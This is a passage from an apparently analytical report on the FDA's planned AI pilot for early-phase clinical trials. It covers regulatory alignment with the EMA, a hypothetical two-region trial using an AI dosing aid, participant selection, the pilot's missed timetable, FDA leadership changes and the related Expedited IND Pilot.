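- **Acceptance.** One regulator relies on another's assessment instead of repeating it.

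Two regulators could agree that testing should match the risk, yet one might be satisfied with 60 test cases while the other wanted 300. They could also read the same report and disagree about whether the model is good enough. The hardest kind of alignment to achieve is for one regulator to accept another's assessment, though this already happens elsewhere in drug regulation. The US and the EU rely on each other's routine inspections of drug factories, but the FDA first assessed each EU country's inspectorate.

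The other respondents asked for things that overlap with alignment without using the word.

| Respondent | Request | Kind of alignment it could support |
|---|---|---|
| BIO | Consider global alignment | Any of them |
| PhRMA | Consider whether anyone has already assessed a tool for the proposed use | Acceptance, if a foreign regulator's assessment counts |
| Duke-Margolis | Share any frameworks for weighing benefits and risks that come out of the pilot | Shared documents, if other regulators adopt them |
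| ACRO | Build on existing standards, several of them international | Shared principles and documents |

ACRO, whose members work in more than 90 countries, also wants the FDA to evaluate some AI methods once, at the "platform level", so that sponsors can use them in many trials without a new technical review each time. This request concerns only the FDA's own acceptance of a method from one trial to the next. Lindus Health, which runs trials in the US and the UK, describes its duties partly in terms of the international guideline on good clinical practice, but makes no request about other regulators in its published response.

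European trade associations have been more specific. At a meeting with regulators in June, they asked for early convergence on principles, terminology, risk assessment and validation approaches, according to notes by the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). Their request covers shared principles and documents but not acceptance.

### Where the regulators stand in late 2026

| Body | In place | Still to come |
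|---|---|---|
| FDA and EMA together | Ten principles for AI in drug development (January 2026) | A shared glossary |
| EMA | A reflection paper on AI (September 2024) | Guidance on AI in clinical development, planned for 2027 |
| EU lawmakers | The AI Act | The proposed Biotech Act |
| UK regulator | Work mainly on AI in medical devices | Updated guidance on software |
| International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) | Guidelines on trial conduct and on modeling | Possibly a guideline on AI |

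The FDA (2026) released joint principles for AI in drug development on 14 January after several months of work with the EMA. Each principle in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) is only a sentence or two long. The agencies want developers to define a model's context of use, match validation and oversight to its risk, and document where the data came from. They also want developers to test the complete system, including how people work with the AI, and schedule checks for problems such as data drift. The last principle is to give users and patients plain-language information about the AI's purpose, performance and limitations. The FDA has therefore already endorsed telling patients about AI, which BIO asked about, though the principle doesn't mention consent forms.

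"Context of use" and "model risk" are also the central terms of the FDA's draft guidance, so the agencies already share some vocabulary. But the principles set no test sizes or performance limits and aren't legally binding. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* still expects them to influence what both agencies want from companies. The FDA's April notice about the pilot referred sponsors to the NIST framework and the FDA's own draft instead of the principles it had published with the EMA three months earlier. Adding the principles to the pilot's rules would take almost no work.

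Citeline's *US FDA Heading In 'The Same Direction' As EMA On AI* reported that Tala Fakhouri called for standard AI terminology across regulators while she was still at the FDA. The FDA and the EMA are now comparing their terms and looking for common ones for a glossary. In notes of a February meeting, the EMA (2026) acknowledged that legal definitions differ between jurisdictions. The joint principles, for example, needed a footnote on "drug" to cover both American and European law. In June the EMA expected to publish the glossary in the last quarter of 2026.

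The EMA finalized its reflection paper on AI on 9 September 2024, according to GaBI Online's *European position paper on AI in medicinal product lifecycle*. The reflection paper offers considerations for using AI safely at each stage of a medicine's lifecycle. On its *Artificial intelligence* web page, the EMA tells developers to read the paper alongside EU law on AI, data protection and medicines.

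In June, the EMA was still scoping and drafting more specific guidance on clinical development. It planned to consult the public on a concept paper first and complete the guidance in 2027. European regulators also scheduled a forum on AI and data for 12–13 November, where industry could comment (EMA, 2026). The associations had asked for templates, checklists and examples, but regulators warned in February that very detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context. The proposed Biotech Act would require the EMA to write guidance on AI in clinical trials and other areas.

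The law firm Simmons & Simmons considers most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle to fall outside the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (*The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles*, 2026). The Act also exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A dosing model built only for a company's own trial may qualify, but a commercial product that hospitals also use in ordinary care would not. If that product is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval, the Act as adopted in 2024 classes it as high-risk. The EU's rules also overlap, and experts at a conference in Barcelona asked for a simpler system, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

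Much of the recent AI work by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) concerns medical devices. A RAPS *Euro Roundup* reports that the MHRA proposed updating its guidance on when software counts as a device and how to define the software's intended purpose. The agency also has a secure sandbox for testing AI-enabled devices in London's health service. This work matters to a drug trial if the trial's dosing software counts as a device. Another *Euro Roundup* reports that, for drug companies more generally, the MHRA has created AdvanceGxP, a service that helps them consider good-practice requirements earlier.

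The ICH brings regulators and industry together to write common technical guidelines. Its guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), covers how to protect participants and keep reliable data. The ICH adopted the main text in January 2025, the EU began applying it that July, and the FDA published it as guidance in September. A sponsor can therefore follow one standard for much of its record-keeping in the EU and the US.

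In June 2026 the ICH adopted GCP Annex 2, which covers data from a wider range of sources. Eglovitch (2026), in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, reports that sponsors must ensure that real-world data are fit for purpose. This requirement would apply to the health-record data in the FDA's real-time trials.

None of the guidelines on which the ICH reported progress in June is specifically about AI, but another ICH guideline, M15, includes AI among the modeling methods it covers. Like the FDA's draft, M15 bases the assessment of models on their question of interest and context of use. The EMA has begun to put M15 into practice, and in May 2026 it launched a pilot that gives scientific advice to companies whose development programs depend heavily on modeling.

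### One trial in two regions

Suppose a company is testing a new cancer drug at two hospitals in the United States, one in Germany and one in Spain. After each group of three participants, an AI dosing aid uses their side effects, blood tests and drug levels to recommend the next group's dose. A committee of doctors then chooses the dose. All four hospitals enroll people into the same groups, so each decision applies in both the United States and Europe.

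In the US, the company files an IND, which the FDA has 30 days to review, and gets an institutional review board's approval. In the EU, it files one application for Germany and Spain, and the two countries' regulators and ethics committees have up to about 60 days to decide, or longer if they have questions. The EMA doesn't approve trials, so even complete agreement between the FDA and the EMA wouldn't determine how German and Spanish reviewers judge the dosing aid. A planned coordination group on AI guidance may help, since European regulators expect it to cover trials as well as marketing approvals.

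| What the company documents | For the US | For the EU | Can one file serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the trial chooses doses | Protocol in the IND | Protocol in the trial application | Yes |
| Evidence that the dosing aid is reliable | The seven steps in the FDA's draft | No AI-specific format yet | Mostly |
| Data, model versions and decisions | FDA rules on electronic records, plus E6(R3) | E6(R3) and EU rules | Mostly |
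| Information for participants | Consent form and any authorization to use health records | Consent form in the local language, with data protection information | No |
| Transfer of data between regions | American privacy rules | EU rules on sending personal data abroad | No |
| Legal status of the software | American device law | EU device law and the AI Act | No |

The company could write one technical file on the dosing aid, organized by the FDA's seven steps because European regulators haven't set a format. A one-page index could show where the file covers each of the ten joint principles. The German and Spanish reviewers might still ask for more tests.

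The legal documents are harder to combine. Every consent form could describe the dosing aid in the same way, but German participants must also be told who controls their data and what rights they have over it. The company also has to work out whether the dosing aid is a medical device under each of two sets of laws, and the answers might differ.

### When the model changes during the trial

In the fourth month, the vendor finds an error in how the dosing aid handles kidney function. Correcting it lowers the recommended dose for the next group from 40 mg to 30 mg. The correction changes the dosing method, so the company treats it as a protocol amendment.

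In the US, submitting the amendment and getting the review board's approval might take a week. In the EU, a change likely to substantially affect participants' safety or the reliability of the data needs authorization first, which can take up to about seven weeks, or longer if regulators have questions. Applied Clinical Trials' *Harnessing AI in European Clinical Trials* reports that the earlier draft of the EMA's reflection paper also called for "special care" in defining what counts as a change in dosing.

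The company can't use the new version in the US and the old one in Europe, because one dose decision covers all four hospitals. If the protocol lets the committee choose a lower dose than the model recommends, the doctors can pick 30 mg while they wait. Otherwise, the company may have to pause enrollment. The exception for immediate danger applies in both regions.

A shared technical file would save the company from writing two explanations of the correction, but it wouldn't remove the seven-week wait. European regulators could remove the wait by relying on the FDA's assessment of the update. A more practical remedy is for the company to include a plan for updates in the original protocol, specifying which corrections it may make, how it will test them and what results would require a new review. Regulators already use these plans for medical devices, where they are called predetermined change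 control plans, and the MHRA has held simulation workshops on them.

Real-time reporting adds another mismatch. If the trial joined the FDA's program, a signal of liver damage at the Spanish hospital could reach the FDA within 24 hours. The Spanish regulator might hear about it days later through ordinary safety reporting, after an FDA official had called the company. The signal-response protocol that ACRO wants should therefore specify who informs regulators in other countries, and how quickly.

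### What alignment would save

The European drug industry federation, EFPIA, welcomed the joint principles as a step toward "global regulatory convergence", according to Health Policy Watch. Its members sell medicines in many countries and would save money if they could prepare one set of evidence. The savings matter more to a small company. Suppose a separate European version of the technical file would take 200 hours to write, and adapting a shared version would take 40. A common format would then save 160 hours per tool, or four weeks of one person's time. In a company with 15 employees, the extra work of a separate version could delay other work on the trial.

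Shared definitions would also let regulators compare results. Suppose experts review 100 of the dosing aid's recommendations and judge 70 exactly right and another 20 off by one dose level. If the FDA counts only exact matches and European regulators count anything within one level, the same model is 70% accurate in one region and 90% in the other, and its vendor would have reason to advertise the higher figure.

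Neither benefit requires the regulators to set the same accuracy threshold. The FDA might accept a dosing aid that gets 70% of its recommendations exactly right when doctors check every one, while another regulator insists on 80%. Each regulator would still know what the other had accepted.

### Should the pilot wait?

Waiting for full alignment could postpone the pilot for years. The EMA doesn't plan to finish its guidance on clinical development until 2027, and that guidance will apply only in Europe. International guidelines can take longer. The ICH issued its draft of Annex 2 in November 2024 and took about 19 months to adopt the final version, even though it made no major changes. A guideline on AI would have to start from the beginning. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* reports that the ICH is revising how it selects new topics, but it may not choose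 AI.

Regulators could also agree on a rule that doesn't work. Suppose they all decided that a doctor's approval was enough to make a dosing aid safe, but doctors then approved nearly everything. The mistake would affect trials everywhere, and changing an international guideline would be slow. If regulators try different approaches, they may learn which works better.

That argument is a stronger objection to common thresholds than to common records. Regulators learn little from having different rules if each counts errors differently, and trial participants gain nothing when a company rewrites the same test results in another format. The FDA and its counterparts could agree now on what to record, and wait for evidence before agreeing on the number of test cases or the amount of human review.

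Accepting another regulator's review carries another risk, because a second review may catch faults that the first one misses. If each regulator independently overlooked 20% of serious faults, both would overlook only 4%. In practice the figure would be higher, since both would read the same company's report and might miss the same faults. Still, giving up the second review makes more sense for a tool that sorts documents than for one that sets doses.

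The pilot could help other regulators even if it started before they were ready. The EMA is still drafting its guidance, so the pilot's results on how doctors use dosing aids could influence that guidance if they arrive in time. At a Drug Information Association meeting, FDA and EMA officials said international collaboration was already shaping their AI policies, according to RAPS's *DIA*.

The FDA and the EMA run a joint group on AI in drug safety monitoring, with the Japanese and Canadian regulators as observers. The FDA could also invite European trial regulators to observe the pilot in the same way, if participating companies agreed to share their confidential data. The German and Spanish reviewers in the example would then know how the FDA had judged the dosing aid before judging it themselves.

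## Who would take part, and what the FDA did after the comments closed

In its notice, the FDA asked what criteria it should use to select sponsors, trials and technologies, and how the pilot could represent organizations of different sizes and abilities. A fair selection has to balance speed and representativeness. Companies and hospitals whose systems are ready would help the pilot get results quickly, but the participants should also resemble everyone who might use the tools later, including those who will struggle with them.

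### Able or representative participants

Suppose the FDA tests an AI safety monitor at two hospitals. One, a university hospital, stores its laboratory results in a form that software can read, and alerts go out within two hours. The other, a community hospital, keeps half of its results as scanned pages, which a nurse types in when there is time, and alerts take four days. Testing only at the university hospital would show that the monitor works but not how long alerts take elsewhere, while testing only at the community hospital might make the AI look like a failure when the scanned pages were the problem.

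The suggested pilot length of three to six months favors participants that can connect their records quickly. If connecting a community hospital's records took four months, a six-month pilot would get two months of data from the hospital, and a three-month pilot would get none.

ACRO would allow the pilot to add community and independent sites only in later phases. In that case, the FDA might write its standards after the first stage, based on the hospitals that found the work easiest. To guard against this, the Milken Institute (2026) wants the agency to publish the pilot's lessons before it expands the program or drafts any guidance. It also wants community sites included from the start, and warns that real-time trials could otherwise become "a high-speed lane" for sponsors and sites that already had advantages.

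The institute argues that trials fail to enroll enough ordinary patients mainly because of poor infrastructure, incentives and access, and less because of technology. Community sites often have to use more than a dozen unconnected computer systems for a single study, and many can't easily search their own health records for eligible patients. These problems could keep a site from enrolling anyone, even if a sponsor gave it an excellent patient-matching tool.

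The institute's minimum is only one community or other non-academic site in the whole pilot. The FDA could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a single site. If half of all community hospitals couldn't connect their records, one chosen at random would still succeed half the time, while three chosen at random would all succeed only about 13% of the time.

The institute also wants the FDA to admit participants with several levels of AI experience, look beyond cancer and rare diseases, and include trials started by doctors or universities. Both of the FDA's real-time trials are cancer studies run by large companies, so these criteria would considerably change the mix of trials.

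The institute also proposes requiring participants to use electronic consent forms, which only about 40% of studies used as of 2025, and it says community sites often lack a standard system for them. The requirement would shut out those sites, which the institute wants to help, unless someone paid for the system and trained the staff. The institute does ask the FDA to tailor technical help to each site's needs and to publish an open format for sending signals to the agency. A published format would let a small hospital or a new vendor build its own connection instead of buying one from a company already in the program.

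Premier also asked the FDA to prioritize community health systems and underserved patients. It argues that AI and data from routine care can make trial participants more representative, and it wants tools that identify eligible patients during doctor's visits. Premier's hospital customers would benefit from being included, but its case doesn't depend on that, because a patient who lives three hours from the nearest cancer center may never hear about a trial there, however good the center's software is.

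Premier also asked the FDA to clarify how federal anti-kickback law applies. The law forbids payments meant to influence where doctors send patients or what they prescribe when a federal program pays for the care. A drug company that gives a poor hospital free software for a trial may worry that prosecutors will see the gift as a reward for prescribing its other drugs. If its lawyers can't rule that out, the company may prefer a university hospital that already owns the software.

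The case for community sites is weaker for some Phase 1 trials. A first test in people needs staff who can take blood through the night and treat a sudden reaction within minutes, and many small hospitals can't provide this. Greater access is a doubtful benefit for healthy volunteers, who take the risks without any prospect of treatment. The case is strongest for Phase 1b or early Phase 2 trials in patients with few other options. For those trials, ACRO suggests a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which an academic center works with community sites it already knows. The center could give the first doses and handle emergencies, and the community sites could do the later checkups and blood tests.

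ACRO wants the sponsors to be a representative sample of emerging, mid-size and large companies, but "representative" could mean different things. In a pilot with ten places, emerging companies would get about seven if places followed each group's share of trial starts, but only three or four if they were divided equally among the three groups.

A simple lottery guarantees neither. Suppose 40 trials apply for the ten places, and only six belong to emerging companies because other emerging companies lack the staff to apply. The lottery would have about a 15% chance of picking none of the six. ACRO proposes reserving places for smaller companies and letting them pair with an experienced partner. The FDA could still draw lots within each group, which would keep the comparison between admitted and rejected trials fair.

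### PhRMA's requests about meetings

According to Al-Faruque, PhRMA asked the FDA to hold pre-meetings with participants and to confirm that taking part in the pilot wouldn't delay or replace their standard regulatory meetings.

Before the first participant gets a dose, a pre-meeting would let the sponsor and the FDA settle details such as which findings count as signals, what the AI model is for and whom the FDA will call about a problem. PhRMA was asking for something the FDA had already done with the sponsors of its two real-time trials.

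Walsh's suggestion that the agency might eventually need fewer standard meetings also supports the worry about them, although, as Tobolowsky and Valentine recount, he didn't expect this immediately. A delayed meeting could cancel out the time the pilot saved. If AI shortened a company's Phase 1 trial by four weeks, but the FDA postponed the meeting about Phase 2 by six weeks because its reviewers were busy with the pilot, the company would end up two weeks behind.

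The FDA can easily promise not to replace the meetings, but promising not to delay them is harder because the pilot would probably need the same reviewers, and pre-meetings would take up more of their time. If the agency protected the participants' meetings without adding staff, companies outside the pilot might wait longer for theirs. A small pilot would limit that problem. PhRMA also asked the FDA to apply what it had learned from earlier pilots, which should include how many reviewer hours each participant needed.

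### The timetable the FDA missed

In April the FDA said that it would launch the pilot in the summer, finalize the selection criteria in July and finish choosing participants in August. The extra month for comments made the July date difficult to meet, since the agency would have had about four weeks to read almost 240 responses and write the criteria. A one-month delay would have moved the criteria to August and the choice of participants to September.

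As of 6 December 2026, the FDA did not appear to have published the criteria or a list of participants, announced a new timetable, or canceled the pilot.

The lack of published selection criteria is stronger evidence of a delay than the lack of a published list of participants. The FDA might choose participants and leave the companies to reveal their own involvement because of the confidentiality rules for INDs. But companies can't apply under criteria they haven't seen. The FDA could have invited a few sponsors privately, though that would differ from the process it described in April.

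Waiting is hardest for small companies. A biotechnology firm with 12 months of funding that delayed a Phase 1 trial from August to December, hoping to enter the pilot, would have used up a third of its money. A large company could start its trial and offer the pilot a different one later.

### Who leads the work now

Makary stepped down on 12 May, two weeks after announcing the initiative and before the original deadline for comments. Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* (2026) describes upheaval inside the agency, disputes over drug approvals and tensions with the White House during his 13 months in office. President Trump named Kyle Diamantas, the FDA's deputy commissioner for food, as acting commissioner. Diamantas still held that position in November.

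Walsh left at around the same time. His departure got less attention, and the reports of it come from the trade press. Schell wrote on 5 June that Makary and Walsh, the initiative's two most visible champions, had both left and that nobody had yet replaced them as champions.

Under the FDA's notice, Mallika Mundkur, rather than either man, was to coordinate the pilot's daily work, and ACRO still addressed its comments to her in late June. But a coordinator in the commissioner's office needs the centers to supply reviewers and recruit sponsors, and the centers were changing leaders too. Tracy Beth Høeg lost her job as acting head of the drug center after Makary's departure, and her deputy took over in May.

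RAPS (2026) reported on September 9 that the FDA had chosen permanent center directors and a deputy commissioner for AI. The FDA doesn't appear to have said who will lead the pilot, though the new deputy might seem the natural person to take it over.

The departures probably contributed to the delay, though the FDA hasn't given a reason for it. They can't be the whole explanation, because under the same acting commissioner the agency went from requesting comments on another early-phase pilot to accepting applications in 12 weeks.

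### The Expedited IND Pilot

That program is the Expedited IND Pilot, part of Operation TrialBlazer, the health department's initiative to speed up clinical trials. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) reports that the pilot was first mentioned publicly in June. The FDA asked for comments that month. On 15 September, it announced the final design and began taking applications, with a deadline of 30 October (FDA, 2026).

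Because both pilots concern early-phase trials and both started with a request for information in the same year, they are easy to confuse.

| | AI pilot | Expedited IND Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of development | Phase 1 and the move to Phase 2 | From identifying a drug to its first trial in people |
| Main method | AI tools, perhaps with real-time reporting | Outside experts and earlier FDA review |
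| Request for comments | April | June |
| Final design | None published by 6 December | 15 September |
| Applications | No opening date announced | Closed on 30 October |

The two pilots overlap at one point, the FDA's decision on whether a Phase 1 trial may proceed. The AI pilot aims to improve that decision, while the Expedited IND Pilot aims to improve the application the FDA bases it on.

In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, then acting director of the biologics center, explains why the agency wants a new process. Sponsors usually get one advisory meeting before they file an IND, and it has to cover animal studies, manufacturing and the trial. Existing guidance wasn't written specifically for Phase 1, so companies that fear a clinical hold often submit far more data than the FDA needs.

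In the pilot, a drug company works with a "qualified research institution", such as an academic medical center or a contract research organization. The institution's experts advise the company as it prepares the IND. The FDA reviews each part of the application as it is ready. RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* describes the institutions as helping to both develop and review trial protocols.

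Suppose a company finishes its animal studies in March, its manufacturing data in June and its trial protocol at the end of July. Under the usual process, it files everything on 1 August. Later that month, the FDA finds that one animal study was too short and puts the trial on hold. Repeating the study takes four months, so the trial can't start until about January. In the pilot, the FDA would review the animal studies in April, and the company could finish the repeat study in August while preparing the rest. The trial might then start in September.

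If the FDA finds nothing wrong with the animal studies, the early review saves much less time, because the full application still faces the 30-day review. The FDA says holds are rare, so avoiding them can't be the main benefit for most companies. Skipping unnecessary tests might save more time. Under Operation TrialBlazer, the FDA (2026) also updated a web page in June to explain which manufacturing data a first trial needs, and said companies could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only those data. It also set up a telephone contact center for questions about Phase 1. Even if the actual saving is half the FDA's estimate, clearer instructions could save some companies more time than an AI tool would.

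Mikhail argues for urgency partly by comparing the United States, where he says Phase 1 trials "may take up to two years," with China, where he says they finish in nine months. He compares the slow end of the American range with a single Chinese figure, so the typical gap could be much smaller. He also says that ethics review, hospital contracts and enrollment delay trials after the FDA has let them proceed. An outside institution might help with those steps if it also runs the trial, and Diamantas said the pilot would test whether the partnership speeds up the steps after the FDA's decision.

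The same arrangement could create a conflict of interest. A contract research firm that helps write an application may expect the sponsor to hire it for the trial, which gives it a reason to want the trial to go ahead. The FDA still makes the decision, but it should know about any payment from the sponsor when it weighs the firm's advice.

The program relies on outside experts and rolling review rather than on AI. A company or its partner could use a language model to help draft the application, as many probably do already, but the results wouldn't show whether AI improves early-phase trials. The program does give contract research organizations a direct role, which ACRO had requested for the AI pilot.

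In November, Diamantas told the annual meeting of Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, that the Expedited IND Pilot had drawn significant public interest, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. Applications had closed by then, so the number of companies that applied would measure interest better than his description.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), another part of the health department, funds ambitious medical research and has taken up ideas closer to the AI pilot. The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H launches SURPASS program to accelerate clinical trials* (2026) reported on 2 October that the agency had launched Simulation-augmented, Real-time Platform Adaptive Seamless Trials (SURPASS) and three related projects. The program aims to combine platform trials, which test several treatments under one study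 plan, with simulation, real-time data and a continuous path between phases. ARPA-H can pay for such trials, but only the FDA can decide what evidence it will accept from them.

### Which requests the FDA has answered

The FDA doesn't appear to have published a response to the comments. Some of its other statements relate to what the respondents asked, though it made several of them before the comment period closed.

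| Request | Who asked | The FDA's public position by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the main aim is real-time reporting or AI | BIO; PhRMA asked how the two fit together | No answer |
| Define the data it would see | BIO | Signals, not patient-level data, but nothing on how thoroughly anyone must check the underlying data |
| Explain how the FDA would use its own AI in the pilot | PhRMA | General descriptions of its AI tools, but not of their role in the pilot |
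| Set rules for consent forms, protocol amendments and human review | BIO | Existing rules and joint principles with the EMA cover part of this, with nothing specific to the pilot |
| Say how much documentation the NIST framework requires | BIO | No answer |
| Define success and allow enough time to measure it | BIO and Duke-Margolis | No final metrics or length |
| Hold pre-meetings and protect standard meetings | PhRMA | No answer |
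| Consider alignment with other regulators | BIO | Joint principles and a planned glossary with the EMA, neither of them specific to the pilot |

The selection criteria could answer several of these requests at once. If the FDA required every trial to use an AI model but made a live data feed optional, companies would know that the pilot was mainly about AI. If it required trial participants to authorize access to their health records, BIO would know where the data would come from. Other answers don't depend on the pilot's design. For example, the FDA could confirm now that companies in the pilot would keep their standard meetings, and companies could plan their 2027 trials accordingly.
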